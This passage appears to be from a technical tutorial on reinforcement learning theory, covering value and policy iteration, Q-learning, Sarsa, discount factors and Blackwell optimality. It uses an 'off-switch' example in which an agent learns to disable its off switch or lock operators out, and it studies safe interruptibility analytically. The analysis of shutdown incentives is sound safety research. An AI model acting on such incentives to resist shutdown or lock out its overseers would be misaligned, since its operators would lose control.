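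Let $\Delta$ be the smallest action gap in the process, and suppose that, for some constant $c$, every entry of $Q$ is within $\delta < \Delta/2$ of $Q^* + c$. Adding $c$ to every entry does not change the ranking of actions, so the argument for errors smaller than half the gap still applies, and the greedy policy is optimal. Applying the Bellman operator to $Q^* + c$ gives $Q^* + \gamma c$, and Lee proves that the updated table is within $\gamma\delta$ of that. The greedy policy therefore remains optimal at every later update.

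In the off-switch example the smallest gap is 5, so $\delta$ must be below 2.5. After $k$ updates from zero, the entries for "disable" and "continue" are both too low by $10 \times 0.9^k$, and the other three are correct. The best constant is halfway between this error and zero, which leaves a distance of $5 \times 0.9^k$. This distance is 2.66 after six updates and 2.39 after seven, so the criterion is first met at the seventh update, which is also when the policy changes. If we ignore the constant and require the whole error to fall below 2.5, we get Lee's simpler bound of 14 updates.

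The difference grows with the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the greedy policy is optimal from the sixth update onward, although the table's value for Working after that update is 5.85 and the true value is 100. The simpler bound on the number of updates needed is 75.

Lee also shows that the part of the error that matters can shrink faster than $\gamma^k$. In a three-state process with random transitions and $\gamma = 0.95$, the rate under the optimal policy is about 0.53 per update. This speed-up depends on different starting points leading to the same place. It disappears if some policy has two separate cycles, or never leaves a cycle of more than one step. Deterministic processes very often have such policies. For example, Working and Off are separate cycles under "disable, continue", and the distance in the off-switch example shrinks by a factor of exactly 0.9 per update.

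A greedy policy can also be optimal by accident and stop being optimal after an update. For example, the greedy policy is optimal for an initial table with 5 for "disable", 1 for "continue" and 0 elsewhere. One update changes "disable" to 0.9 and "serve" to 4, and the greedy policy then chooses "serve" until the sixth update. Waiting until the policy stops changing doesn't help either, because in the run from zeros it stayed the same for six updates before it changed. The one-step test is a better check, since it already rejects the greedy policy "serve, continue" after the first update from zeros.

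### Policy iteration

Policy iteration makes this check in every round. In Howard's version:

1. Choose any policy.
2. Solve its Bellman equations and compute the Q-function of the policy.
3. In every state where some action has a positive advantage, switch to the action with the highest value. Leave the other states alone.
4. If no state changed, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

Under the initial policy "serve, stop" with $\gamma = 0.9$, Start is worth 4 and Working is worth 0. Disabling is worth 0, less than the 4 from serving, while continuing is worth 1, more than the 0 from stopping, so the agent switches only from "stop" to "continue". Under the new policy, Working is worth 10 and disabling is worth 9, so the agent switches from "serve" to "disable". A third evaluation shows that no further switch would improve the policy. Two improvements are therefore enough to reach the optimal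 policy and its exact values, which value iteration only approaches.

The method always terminates. Each new policy has a higher value in at least one state and a lower value in none, so no policy repeats, and there are only finitely many policies. The final policy passes the one-step test, so it is optimal.

A round of policy iteration usually takes more computation than a round of value iteration because it requires solving a system of equations. With random transitions, a round takes up to the order of $n^3$ operations for $n$ states (Scherrer, 2013, *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*). In a deterministic process, evaluating the policy takes much less computation, because working backwards from the cycles visits each state only a fixed number of times.

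Howard's version makes all the switches at once. Dantzig's rule, which George Dantzig introduced for the simplex method in linear programming, makes only the single switch with the largest advantage and then evaluates the policy again. From "disable, stop", Howard's version needs two rounds, as we saw earlier. Dantzig's rule needs three, switching to "serve", then to "continue", then back to "disable". Switching only to "continue" would have reached the optimum in one round.

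### How many rounds these methods need

Computer scientists call an algorithm strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations it uses is at most a polynomial in the number of states and actions, whatever the rewards and the discount factor. Value iteration is not strongly polynomial. Suppose the reward for serving is one million and $\gamma = 0.9999999$. Disabling the switch is worth almost ten million, but value iteration from zeros needs about 1.05 million updates before the value of "disable" exceeds that of "serve". Adding a zero to the reward and a nine to the discount factor multiplies the number of updates by ten. Policy iteration from "serve, stop" still needs two improvements.

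For a fixed discount factor, Howard's version has a good guarantee. With $n$ states and $m$ state-action pairs, Scherrer proves that it stops after at most

$$(m-n)\left\lceil \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \right\rceil$$

rounds. For 50 states with two actions in each, the bound is 1,200 rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 23,050 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Scherrer adds that on randomly generated processes the method often needs fewer rounds than there are states.

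The bound becomes useless as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For a long time nobody knew whether Howard's version was nevertheless fast on deterministic processes. In the worst examples, including those of Asadi and colleagues, the number of rounds grew with the square of the number of states. A 2012 conjecture held that the number of rounds never exceeds the number of state-action pairs.

Zhong and Ye settled the question in September 2026 with the exponentially slow examples mentioned earlier. A related construction for long-run average rewards, with at most four actions per state, refutes the conjecture.

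Their proof makes policy iteration count in binary. The policy encodes a $d$-bit number, and the choice of action in certain states sets each bit. A bit that is 1 adds reward to a long cycle, and each bit adds about twice as much as the one below it. Going from 0111 to 1000 therefore raises the value, although three bits lose their reward. All $2^d$ numbers, in counting order, correspond to policies of increasing value, so requiring each new policy to be better doesn't prevent policy iteration from passing through nearly all of them.

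The difficult part is to make the method add 1 each time, since setting every bit to 1 at once would be better still. Zhong and Ye keep two copies of the number, and each addition takes five rounds:

1. Every bit in the first copy switches to 1, while the second copy keeps the old number. Side branches, whose values depend on whether all the lower bits are 1, mark the bits that should be 0 in the next number.
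2. The marked bits switch to 0, so the first copy now holds the next number.
3. The first copy closes into a cycle of its own, with a higher value than the old one.
4. The higher value makes it worthwhile for the states of the second copy to lead into the new cycle.
5. The second copy takes over the new number, and the connections between the copies reset.

Short chains of extra states delay some of the switches so that they happen in this order. A 20-bit counter uses 2,369 states and takes more than 5.2 million rounds, while a 30-bit counter uses 3,549 states and takes more than 5.3 billion. Stopping early doesn't help much, because just halving the initial distance from the optimal value at a given state can take exponentially many rounds.

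This doesn't contradict Scherrer's bound, because $1/(1-\gamma)$ has more than 1,400 digits in the 20-bit process. No one would choose such a discount factor for an application, and the bound still holds at $\gamma = 0.99$. The slow examples also need a suitable starting policy, but they don't need enormous rewards. The number of rounds can grow faster than any polynomial even when the rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 88.

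Dantzig's rule avoids the problem on deterministic processes. Post and Ye proved that it needs at most on the order of $n^3 m^2 \log^2 n$ switches, for any discount factor. Most switches only improve the paths that lead into a policy's existing cycles, and these improvements run out after polynomially many switches. The next switch must then create a new cycle, which removes at least a fraction $1/n$ (2% with 50 states) of the remaining gap to the optimum, summed over all states.

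In Howard's version a new cycle appears even sooner, within $n$ rounds, but Scherrer found no similar guarantee for how much it gains, because simultaneous switches can interfere with each other. The binary counter relies on this interference. On the four-bit version, Dantzig's rule can set each bit to 1 once and never change it back. Zhong and Ye call the difference between the rules a "price of algorithmic anarchy", since Howard's rule chooses the best action for each state separately.

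*Simple Strategy-Iteration with Dantzig's Rule is not Strongly Polynomial* (2026) shows that the favourable result fails for deterministic games in which two players take turns. For an ordinary deterministic process with a single discount factor, Post and Ye cite a specialised algorithm that is faster in theory than either version. It takes on the order of $mn$ operations, which is about 5,000 for 50 states and 100 state-action pairs, up to a constant factor. Howard's version remains popular because it is simple, also handles random transitions, and, as Asadi and colleagues note, does well in experiments.

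### Q-learning

All these methods need $f$ and $r$. An agent that doesn't know them can still act and observe what happens. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table of estimates. Whenever the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\Big].$$

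The target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, is the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation with the observed reward and next state. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards the target.

Watkins and Dayan published the classic convergence proof in 1992. The estimates converge to $Q^*$ with probability 1 if the table has a separate entry for every state-action pair, the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. For each pair, the step sizes must sum to infinity, so that the estimate can recover from any starting value, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that random fluctuations die out. A step size of $1/n$ at the $n$-th update of a pair meets both conditions.

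An action that ends the process and gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability shows why the step size has to shrink. With $\alpha = 1$, the estimate jumps between 0 and 2 forever. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it eventually fluctuates around the correct value of 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.23. With $\alpha = 1/n$, it is the average of all the rewards so far, which converges to 1.

A deterministic process has no such fluctuations, so a step size of 1 is enough. The update then replaces the entry with the target. Let $E$ be the largest error in the table. By the contraction property, the new entry has an error of at most $\gamma E$. Therefore, no update can raise the largest error, and once the agent has tried every pair, all errors are at most $\gamma E$. After it has tried every pair again, they are at most $\gamma^2 E$, and so on. In effect, the agent performs value iteration one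 entry at a time, in the order it visits the pairs.

### A learner that never explores

The condition that the agent keeps trying every action is essential. Suppose a Q-learner in the off-switch example starts with a table of zeros, uses $\alpha = 1$ and always takes the action with the highest estimate. Off has a fixed value of 0, and a new run begins at Start whenever the agent reaches Off. In the first run, "serve" and "disable" are tied. If the agent serves, the entry for "serve" becomes $4 + 0.9 \times 0 = 4$. This is now the highest estimate, so the agent serves in every later run, and the entry for "disable" stays at 0 instead of reaching 9.

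Nothing in the agent's experience reveals the mistake. Its estimate for serving is exactly right, so further updates leave the table unchanged, whatever the step size. The agent has never compared the two actions, but an evaluator who watched it serve ten thousand times might conclude that it had learned to leave the off switch alone.

Trying the other action once isn't enough either. Suppose the experimenters force the agent to disable the switch once and end the run after the agent has continued six times. The update for "disable" comes first, when the estimates for Working are still 0, so the estimate for "disable" stays at 0. The estimate for "continue" then rises to 4.686. In the next run the agent serves again. If the experimenters force it to disable the switch a second time, the estimate for "disable" becomes $0.9 \times 4.686 = 4.217$, and from then on the agent disables the switch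 without being forced. If the first run had included only five continuations, the second try would have given 3.686, and the agent would have gone back to serving.

The usual remedy is to take a random action in a small fraction of steps. Another is to start with estimates that are too high. No return in this process can exceed $4/(1-0.9) = 40$, so we can start every entry outside Off at 40. Serving lowers its entry to 4, and the agent then tries disabling because that entry is still 40. If $\alpha = 1$ and every entry starts at or above its true value, no entry can fall below its true value, because each target is computed from entries that are not too low.

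The agent could also store what it observes. In a deterministic process, trying each of the five state-action pairs once reveals the complete model, and policy iteration can then compute the optimal action values from it. Chen and colleagues call such methods model-based and methods like Q-learning model-free. They report that, with random transitions, model-based methods can make the best possible use of limited data, whereas standard Q-learning sometimes needs more data than necessary. Q-learning has the advantage of not having to store a model, which can be much larger than the table of values.

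### Sarsa

Sarsa is a variant of Q-learning that uses the next action the agent actually takes, $a'$, instead of the best one:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\, r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big].$$

Sarsa is named after the state, action, reward, state and action used in each update. For a fixed policy $\pi$, including any random exploration, its estimates converge to $Q^\pi$ under conditions like those for Q-learning. Sarsa is therefore an on-policy method, because it learns the value of the policy that produces the data, whereas Q-learning is off-policy because it can learn $Q^*$ from data produced by another policy.

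Sarsa and Q-learning can rank actions differently. Suppose exploration makes the agent stop in 20% of its steps in Working. Sarsa's estimate for "continue" then converges to the solution of $x = 1 + 0.9 \times 0.8\,x$, which is about 3.57. Its estimate for disabling the switch is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 3.57 \approx 2.57$, which is less than the 4 for serving, so serving ranks higher. Under Q-learning, disabling ranks higher, with an estimate of 9.

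Both tables are correct, because an agent that keeps exploring at this rate earns more by serving, while one that no longer explores earns more by disabling the switch. The two recommendations are the same as long as the agent stops by accident in fewer than one in nine of its steps in Working. If exploration decreases to zero slowly enough that the agent keeps trying every state-action pair, Sarsa's estimates also converge to $Q^*$.

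A step size of 1 does not work for Sarsa in general, even in a deterministic process, because the target depends on the next action, which the agent's policy may choose at random. The same transition from Working to Working has the target $1 + 0.9\,Q(\text{Working}, \text{continue})$ if the agent continues next, and $1$ if it stops.

### Interruptions during learning

The difference between the two methods matters if people sometimes override the agent. An operator might press a red button to take a robot out of a dangerous situation. If the robot loses reward each time, it may learn to prevent the interruptions, for example by disabling the button (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *New paper safely interruptible agents*, 2016). The paper announced there, Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), defines an agent as safely interruptible if, roughly, interruptions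 during training don't change the policy it learns in the long run. It proves that Q-learning already has this property and that Sarsa needs a small modification. It also extends the idea to idealised agents, too powerful for any computer to run, in arbitrary computable deterministic environments.

We can see the effect by extending the off-switch example. Suppose the operators can still take over by hand in Working after the agent has disabled the switch, and that they make the agent stop in 20% of steps. Suppose also that Working has a third action, "lock", which gives a reward of 0 and leads to a new state where the agent can continue undisturbed. Without takeovers, continuing has value 10 and locking has value $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the agent has no reason to lock the operators out.

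With Sarsa, the agent learns to lock because the targets include the forced stops. The estimate for "continue" falls to at most $1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 9 = 7.48$, while the estimate for "lock" stays at 9. In Q-learning, the target for "continue" uses the best next action even if the operators have just forced a different one. The estimates remain 10 and 9, so the agent keeps working despite the takeovers. The modified Sarsa also ranks "continue" above "lock", because it uses the action that the agent's own policy would have chosen instead of the one that the operators imposed.

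The result depends on how interruptions appear in the agent's records. The Q-learning calculation assumes that a takeover appears as the action "stop". If it appears instead as an outcome of "continue", so that continuing sometimes leads to Off, Q-learning treats it as part of the environment. Continuing is then worth 7.48 again, and the Q-learner locks the operators out too.

The conditions of the convergence theorem must also hold despite the interruptions. If the operators blocked "disable" every time, the agent would never try it, and its estimate of that action's value would never change. The agent would then serve only until somebody let it explore.

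Even when all the conditions hold, a safely interruptible agent may still resist shutdown. Safe interruptibility guarantees only that interruptions don't affect what the agent learns. In the original off-switch example, Q-learning converges to values of 9 for disabling the switch and 4 for serving, so the agent learns to disable it. This incentive comes from the rewards and transitions, so any method that learns $Q^*$ correctly will reproduce it.

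### What neural networks change

A table is only practical if there are few enough states to list. For larger problems, a neural network computes the estimates from a description of the state and action, and training adjusts the network's parameters. The convergence proofs for tables don't apply to networks. The proof for step size 1 relied on each update changing only one entry, but in a network, an update for one pair also changes the estimates for others. Chen and colleagues mostly restrict their theory to tables.

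Estimates can grow without limit even when they share only one parameter. Suppose the estimate for "disable" in Start is $w$ and the estimate for "continue" in Working is $2w$, while "stop" stays at 0. Each update moves $w$ in proportion to the error and to how strongly the estimate depends on $w$, as in ordinary gradient training. When the agent disables the switch, the target is $0.9 \times 2w = 1.8w$, so $w$ rises by $0.8\,\alpha w$, which raises the next target too. If the agent trains only on this transition, $w$ keeps growing without limit, although the true values are 9 and 10.

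Training on "continue" counteracts this, because each such update changes $w$ by $\alpha(2 - 0.4w)$. For small step sizes, the outcome then depends on the proportions in the data. With one or two continuations for each time the agent disables the switch, $w$ still grows without limit. With $n$ continuations, where $n$ is at least 3, it settles at

$$w = \frac{2n}{0.4n - 0.8}.$$

For $n = 9$ this gives estimates of about 6.4 for "disable" and 12.9 for "continue". For $n = 3$ they are 15 and 30. With a table, the proportions would affect only the speed of learning, as long as every pair keeps occurring.

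This also undermines the guarantee about interruptions. If the operators' takeovers shorten the agent's average stay in Working from nine steps to three, they raise its estimate for disabling the switch from 6.4 to 15, even though the agent uses Q-learning and records every takeover correctly. The targets still don't depend on the forced actions, but the interruptions change how often the agent sees each transition. Large networks have many parameters and needn't fail in this way. Still, the proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible relies on convergence to $Q^*$, and no general theorem guarantees that convergence for networks.

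## How the discount factor changes which policy is optimal

Even an agent that learns $Q^*$ perfectly has learned it for one particular discount factor. The discount factor is part of the objective, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* stresses, so changing it can change which policy is optimal. In the off-switch example, disabling the switch and then continuing has return

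$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \cdots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

while serving has return 4 at every discount factor. The two are equal at $\gamma = 0.8$, the tie we met earlier. Below 0.8 the only optimal policy is "serve, continue", and above 0.8 it is "disable, continue". In Working there is no crossover, because continuing is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and stopping is always worth 0.

In finance, an interest rate of $\rho$ per step corresponds to a discount factor of $\gamma = 1/(1+\rho)$. Disabling the switch is then worth $1/\rho$, the value of a permanent income of 1 per step. The crossover is at $\rho = 25\%$, where this value is 4. If serving had reward $W$ instead of 4, the crossover would be at $\gamma = W/(W+1)$, so for any discount factor below 1, a large enough $W$ makes serving optimal.

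We can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the process continues, which *Why wait?* (2026) relates to the risk of death in biological models. Under this reading, the optimal policy changes when the average length of the process is five steps.

On either reading, $\gamma$ applies to a specific step length. Suppose a modeller divides each step into three shorter ones, with the reward on the first, and keeps $\gamma = 0.9$. The discount over an original step is now $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so disabling the switch is worth only 2.69 and the agent serves. To keep the original objective, the modeller has to set $\gamma$ to the cube root of 0.9, about 0.965.

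### More than one crossover

Raising the discount factor can change which action is optimal and then change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a deterministic fork where the left branch is best for very small and very large $\gamma$, and the right branch is best for values in between.

A three-state loop has the same property. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 per step, or go round a loop with rewards 4, −13 and 10. One trip is worth

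$$4 - 13\gamma + 10\gamma^2 = (2\gamma - 1)(5\gamma - 4).$$

This is positive when $\gamma$ is below 0.5, negative between 0.5 and 0.8, and positive again above 0.8. (The value of going round forever is this amount divided by $1-\gamma^3$, which has the same sign.) An evaluator who tried only 0.4 and 0.9 would find that the agent goes round the loop both times, and might wrongly conclude that the discount factor makes no difference.

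### A fixed number of steps

Without discounting, as we saw, serving and disabling tie in a run of exactly five steps. This is also the average run length at the discounted crossover. The two match because disabling always earns one less than the number of steps, so only the average length matters. For other rewards, a fixed run length and a random one with the same average can give very different results. If the only reward comes on the tenth action, an agent can never collect it in a five-step run, but it has a 13% chance if the process continues with probability 0.8 after each step.

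With a fixed horizon, an agent in Start should disable the switch if it has six or more steps left and serve if it has four or fewer. In Working, it should always continue. In a ten-step run, the agent should disable the switch immediately, but if its operators hold it in Start for the first six steps, it should then serve because only four steps remain. The agent acts differently in the two runs because it has less time left, not because its goal has changed, though someone comparing them might think it had.

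A process can have both a deadline and a discount factor. In a ten-step run, the crossover is at about $\gamma = 0.83$ instead of 0.8. In a five-step run, any discounting makes serving strictly better.

### Average reward

One way to avoid choosing a discount factor is to maximise the average reward per step,

$$g^\pi(s) = \lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, \pi(s_t)).$$

In a deterministic process, a policy's average reward is the mean reward around the cycle it ends up in. A policy is average-optimal if no other policy has a higher average from any state. In the off-switch example, "disable, continue" has an average of 1 from Start and every other policy has an average of 0, so it is the only average-optimal policy.

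A larger reward for serving can't raise its average reward above 0, whereas at $\gamma = 0.9$ any reward above 9 would make the agent serve. Penalties along the way don't lower the average either, so a second way to disable the switch would also be average-optimal even if it carried a penalty of 100.

Bias optimality is a stricter criterion that does count such costs. A policy's bias is the sum of the differences between its rewards and its long-run average reward, $\sum_t (r_t - g^\pi)$, and a policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest bias among the average-optimal policies. Disabling the switch directly has bias $0 - 1 = -1$, and the expensive method has bias −101.

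Average reward can also jump when the policy changes only slightly. If an agent in Working stops with probability 0.001 at each step, it will eventually stop, so its long-run average is 0 instead of 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the same change only lowers the value of Working from 10 to 9.90. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) warn in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that such jumps can make gradient-based methods inefficient.

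### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor from some value up to, but not including, 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite process has such a policy. In the off-switch example, it is "disable, continue". Every Blackwell-optimal policy is average-optimal, but the converse is false. For example, one way of disabling the switch is average-optimal but has a lower return than the direct way at every discount factor.

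For deterministic processes, the lasso formula gives a short proof that the set of optimal policies changes only finitely often:

1. The value of a policy from a state is a finite sum of powers of $\gamma$ plus a polynomial divided by $1-\gamma^c$, where $c$ is the length of the cycle. It is therefore a rational function of $\gamma$, meaning a ratio of two polynomials, and its denominator is never zero for $0 \le \gamma < 1$.
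2. The difference between the values of two policies is also a rational function. Either it is zero everywhere or its numerator has finitely many roots. For "disable, continue" and "serve, continue" from Start, the difference is $(5\gamma - 4)/(1-\gamma)$, whose only root is 0.8.
3. There are finitely many policies and states, so there are finitely many roots in total. Between neighbouring roots no difference changes sign, so the set of optimal policies stays the same.
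4. Above the last root that is less than 1, the set never changes again, so the policies in it are Blackwell-optimal.

With random transitions, solving the Bellman equations for a fixed policy also gives rational functions of the discount factor, so the same argument applies. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states the resulting division of $[0,1)$ into finitely many intervals. An interval can be a single point, as at 0.8, where two policies tie.

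The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which the set of optimal policies no longer changes. It is 0.8 in the off-switch example. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that solving the problem at a $\gamma$ where a Blackwell-optimal policy is optimal may not find that policy, because other policies may be optimal there too. At exactly 0.8, "disable, continue" is optimal, but so is "serve, continue", and a program might return that instead.

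If every run has a fixed maximum length, a Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises the undiscounted total reward. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this for the problems it uses to train language models. It adds that, for any finite collection of such problems, some discount factor below 1 exceeds every problem's threshold.

The proof needs finitely many states. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an environment where an agent can take a reward now or move on to a slightly larger one, and the rewards are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on forever. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the agent should move on twice before taking a reward, and at $\gamma = 0.999$ it should move on thirty times. The best stopping point keeps getting later as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so no policy is Blackwell-optimal. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive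 stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) explains that the proof also fails for risk-averse agents, because their optimal discounted policies may change over time and there are infinitely many such policies.

### How close to 1 the threshold can be

If we had an upper bound on the threshold, we could choose a $\gamma$ above it and solve an ordinary discounted problem. The best explicit bounds come from Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*. For a deterministic process with $n$ states and whole-number rewards between $-W$ and $W$, they prove that the threshold is at most

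$$\frac{B}{B+1}, \qquad B = 4W\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor}.$$

In the off-switch example, $n = 3$ and $W = 4$, so $B = 4 \times 4 \times 6 = 96$ and the bound is about 0.990. The true threshold is 0.8. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) gives an earlier bound, which is 0.9995 here.

The improvement comes from comparing fewer policies. Allamigeon and colleagues show that if the optimal policies ever change, two policies that differ in only one state must tie at the threshold. This follows from the one-step test, which compares only such pairs. In terms of the interest rate $\rho$, each comparison is a polynomial with integer coefficients. Cauchy's bound implies that any positive root of such a polynomial is at least $1/(2h)$, where $h$ is the largest coefficient in absolute value. For serving and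 disabling, the polynomial is $1 - 4\rho$, so the bound gives $\rho \ge 1/8$, and the true root is $1/4$.

For 50 states and rewards between −4 and 4, $B$ is about $4 \times 10^{15}$. A safe $\gamma$ would then differ from 1 by about $2.5 \times 10^{-16}$, close to the smallest difference that double-precision arithmetic can represent. Average optimality is much easier to guarantee, because the corresponding number is 333,200 and any $\gamma$ above 0.999997 is enough. A 1996 bound by Zwick and Paterson gives 4 million instead.

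For fixed $W$, the best upper bounds on $1/(1-\gamma)$ at the threshold grow roughly like $e^{c\sqrt{n}\log n}$ for some constant $c$. The exponent in Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound was of order $n^2$. Gaubert and colleagues had already obtained an exponent of order $\sqrt{n}\log n$, but one of their proofs relied on a published theorem that omitted a necessary condition. The later paper corrects this.

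The worst known deterministic examples grow like $e^{c(n \log n)^{1/3}}$, so there is still a gap. They have the same design as the loop with rewards 4, −13 and 10. The agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or go round a loop whose rewards are the coefficients of a polynomial, and the threshold is the polynomial's largest root below 1. A polynomial with small coefficients can have a root extremely close to 1, so small rewards and simple transitions don't guarantee that a common discount factor such as 0.99 is high enough.

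### Choosing a discount factor in practice

Thresholds close to 1 also occur in very simple processes. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that can stay where it is for a small reward $\varepsilon$ per step, or walk $H$ steps to a place where it receives 1 per step. Walking is better if $\gamma^H > \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the threshold is about 0.955 for a walk of 100 steps and 0.995 for a walk of 1,000, so $\gamma = 0.99$ is high enough for the shorter walk but not the longer one. Denis proves that someone who knows only two of the three quantities (the distance and the two rewards) cannot choose a discount factor that is certain to be high enough.

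A discount factor barely above the threshold doesn't help much either, because the action gap there is tiny. In one of Denis's experiments, $\gamma$ exceeded the threshold of about 0.847 by less than $10^{-10}$. The learning algorithm was guaranteed to be accurate only to within 0.05, but the two policies differed by only about 0.0005, and all five runs ended with the policy that takes the small reward. At $\gamma = 0.85$ all five runs found the better policy, but this was partly luck, because the difference between the policies was still far smaller than 0.05.

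Raising $\gamma$ further can make learning less stable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports this in a task where a network adjusts the settings of a search algorithm. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the discount factor should ideally come from the task, but practitioners often lower it for stability even if the task has no discounting. Training can then optimise a different objective from the one an outside evaluator assumes. If developers train at 0.7 and an evaluator analyses the off-switch example at 0.99, the evaluator will predict that an optimal agent disables the switch, although serving is optimal at 0.7.

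### Discounting that is not exponential

Multiplying by the same $\gamma$ at every step is called exponential discounting. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) notes that economists adopted it for convenience, not because rationality requires it. Many experiments suggest that hyperbolic weights, such as $1/(1+t)$ for a reward $t$ steps ahead, describe people's choices better.

Suppose an agent with these weights can choose between a reward of 10 at step 5 and a reward of 12 at step 6. At step 0, the 12 is worth $12/7 \approx 1.71$ and the 10 is worth $10/6 \approx 1.67$, so the agent plans to wait for the 12. The options tie at step 1, and from step 2 on the agent prefers the 10. At step 5, the 12 is worth only $12/2 = 6$, so the agent takes the 10. With exponential discounting, the agent prefers the same option at every step, the 12 if $\gamma > 5/6$ and the 10 if $\gamma <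 5/6$.

The reversal also breaks the Bellman equation. At step 0 the agent maximises

$$r_0 + \tfrac12 r_1 + \tfrac13 r_2 + \tfrac14 r_3 + \cdots,$$

but at step 1 it maximises $r_1 + \tfrac12 r_2 + \tfrac13 r_3 + \cdots$. No constant factor turns the second sum into the remainder of the first, so the value of the next state, as the agent will calculate it on arrival, is not what the first calculation needs. A single factor works only if each weight is the same multiple of the one before, which forces the weights to be $\gamma^t$.

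We can restore the recursion by letting the clock run on instead of restarting it at every step. The value then depends on the time as well as the state:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \frac{t+1}{t+2}\, V_{t+1}(f(s,a)) \,\Big].$$

Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when the weights it gives future rewards at each later time are proportional to the weights it gave those rewards at the start. A fixed deadline satisfies this condition, but a horizon that moves forward with the agent doesn't. In their environment with rewards 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, an agent that always looks two steps ahead plans to take the next reward instead of the current one. It makes the same plan again at every step, so it never collects anything.

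Hyperbolic weights can also come from uncertainty about how long the process will last. If every continuation probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average of $\gamma^t$ is $1/(1+t)$. But an agent that has survived for five steps has learned that the risk of the process ending is probably low, and *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that its preferences should change to reflect this. After those five steps, the weight of the next step is 6/7 instead of 1/2, so the reward of 12 is worth about 10.3 and the agent keeps to its plan.

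If the clock does restart, "optimal policy" becomes ambiguous. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which buying a gym membership has reward $-1$, working out one step later has reward $-16$, and the benefit one step after that is $30$. At the start, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$. At the gym, working out is worth $-16 + 15 = -1$. A resolute agent keeps to its original plan and works out. A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home and doesn't buy the membership. With exponential discounting, all three definitions of optimality give the ordinary optimal policies.

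The weights $1/(1+t)$ also have an infinite sum, so in the endless off-switch example, disabling the switch would have infinite value, and no finite reward for serving could exceed it.

### Choosing a criterion and testing the conclusion

The criterion should depend on which rewards count. If a system's runs end after a known number of steps and it gains nothing from later runs, a fixed horizon is appropriate. If the process may end with a constant probability at each step, that probability determines $\gamma$. A high discount factor suits a system whose actions have effects long afterwards. Grand-Clément and Petrik recommend Blackwell optimality when no discount factor is natural or known. Average reward suits a factory or a server that runs for years and can recover from a bad start. It is a poor choice if a single irreversible action earns most of the reward, as "serve" may do.

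If several criteria are defensible, we can test whether the conclusion depends on which one we choose. For the discount factor, the one-step test gives an exact answer if we leave $\gamma$ as a symbol. Under "disable, continue", serving has advantage $4 - \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and stopping has advantage $-1/(1-\gamma)$. Neither is positive when $\gamma \ge 0.8$, so the policy is optimal on exactly that range. Under "serve, continue", disabling has advantage $\gamma/(1-\gamma) - 4$, which is not positive when $\gamma \le 0.8$, so that policy is optimal on the rest of the range. In a larger process, we can solve for one discount factor, find the range over which the resulting policy stays optimal, and repeat with a discount factor outside the ranges found so far until they cover every value. Trying a grid of values is easier but can miss a policy that is optimal only on a narrow range.

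When there is a deadline, one run of backward induction also solves the problem for every shorter deadline. In the off-switch example, an optimal agent disables the switch if $\gamma$ is above 0.8, or if it has at least six undiscounted steps left, so a claim about the example should include these conditions.

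## How changes to the reward change the optimal policies

The objective depends on the rewards as well as the discount factor. Designers often adjust rewards, usually to speed up learning or to discourage some behavior. Some adjustments never change which policies are optimal, but others that seem equally harmless can make an agent disable its off switch.

### Changes that keep every optimal policy

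Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the policies keep their order and the optimal policies stay the same. Doubling the rewards in the off-switch example at $\gamma = 0.9$ makes serving worth 8 and disabling the switch worth 18. Multiplying the rewards by −1 reverses the order, and "disable, stop", with a return of 0, becomes the best policy.

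Adding the same number $b$ to every reward in an endless process, including the reward for staying in Off, raises every return by $b/(1-\gamma)$, so this also leaves their order unchanged.

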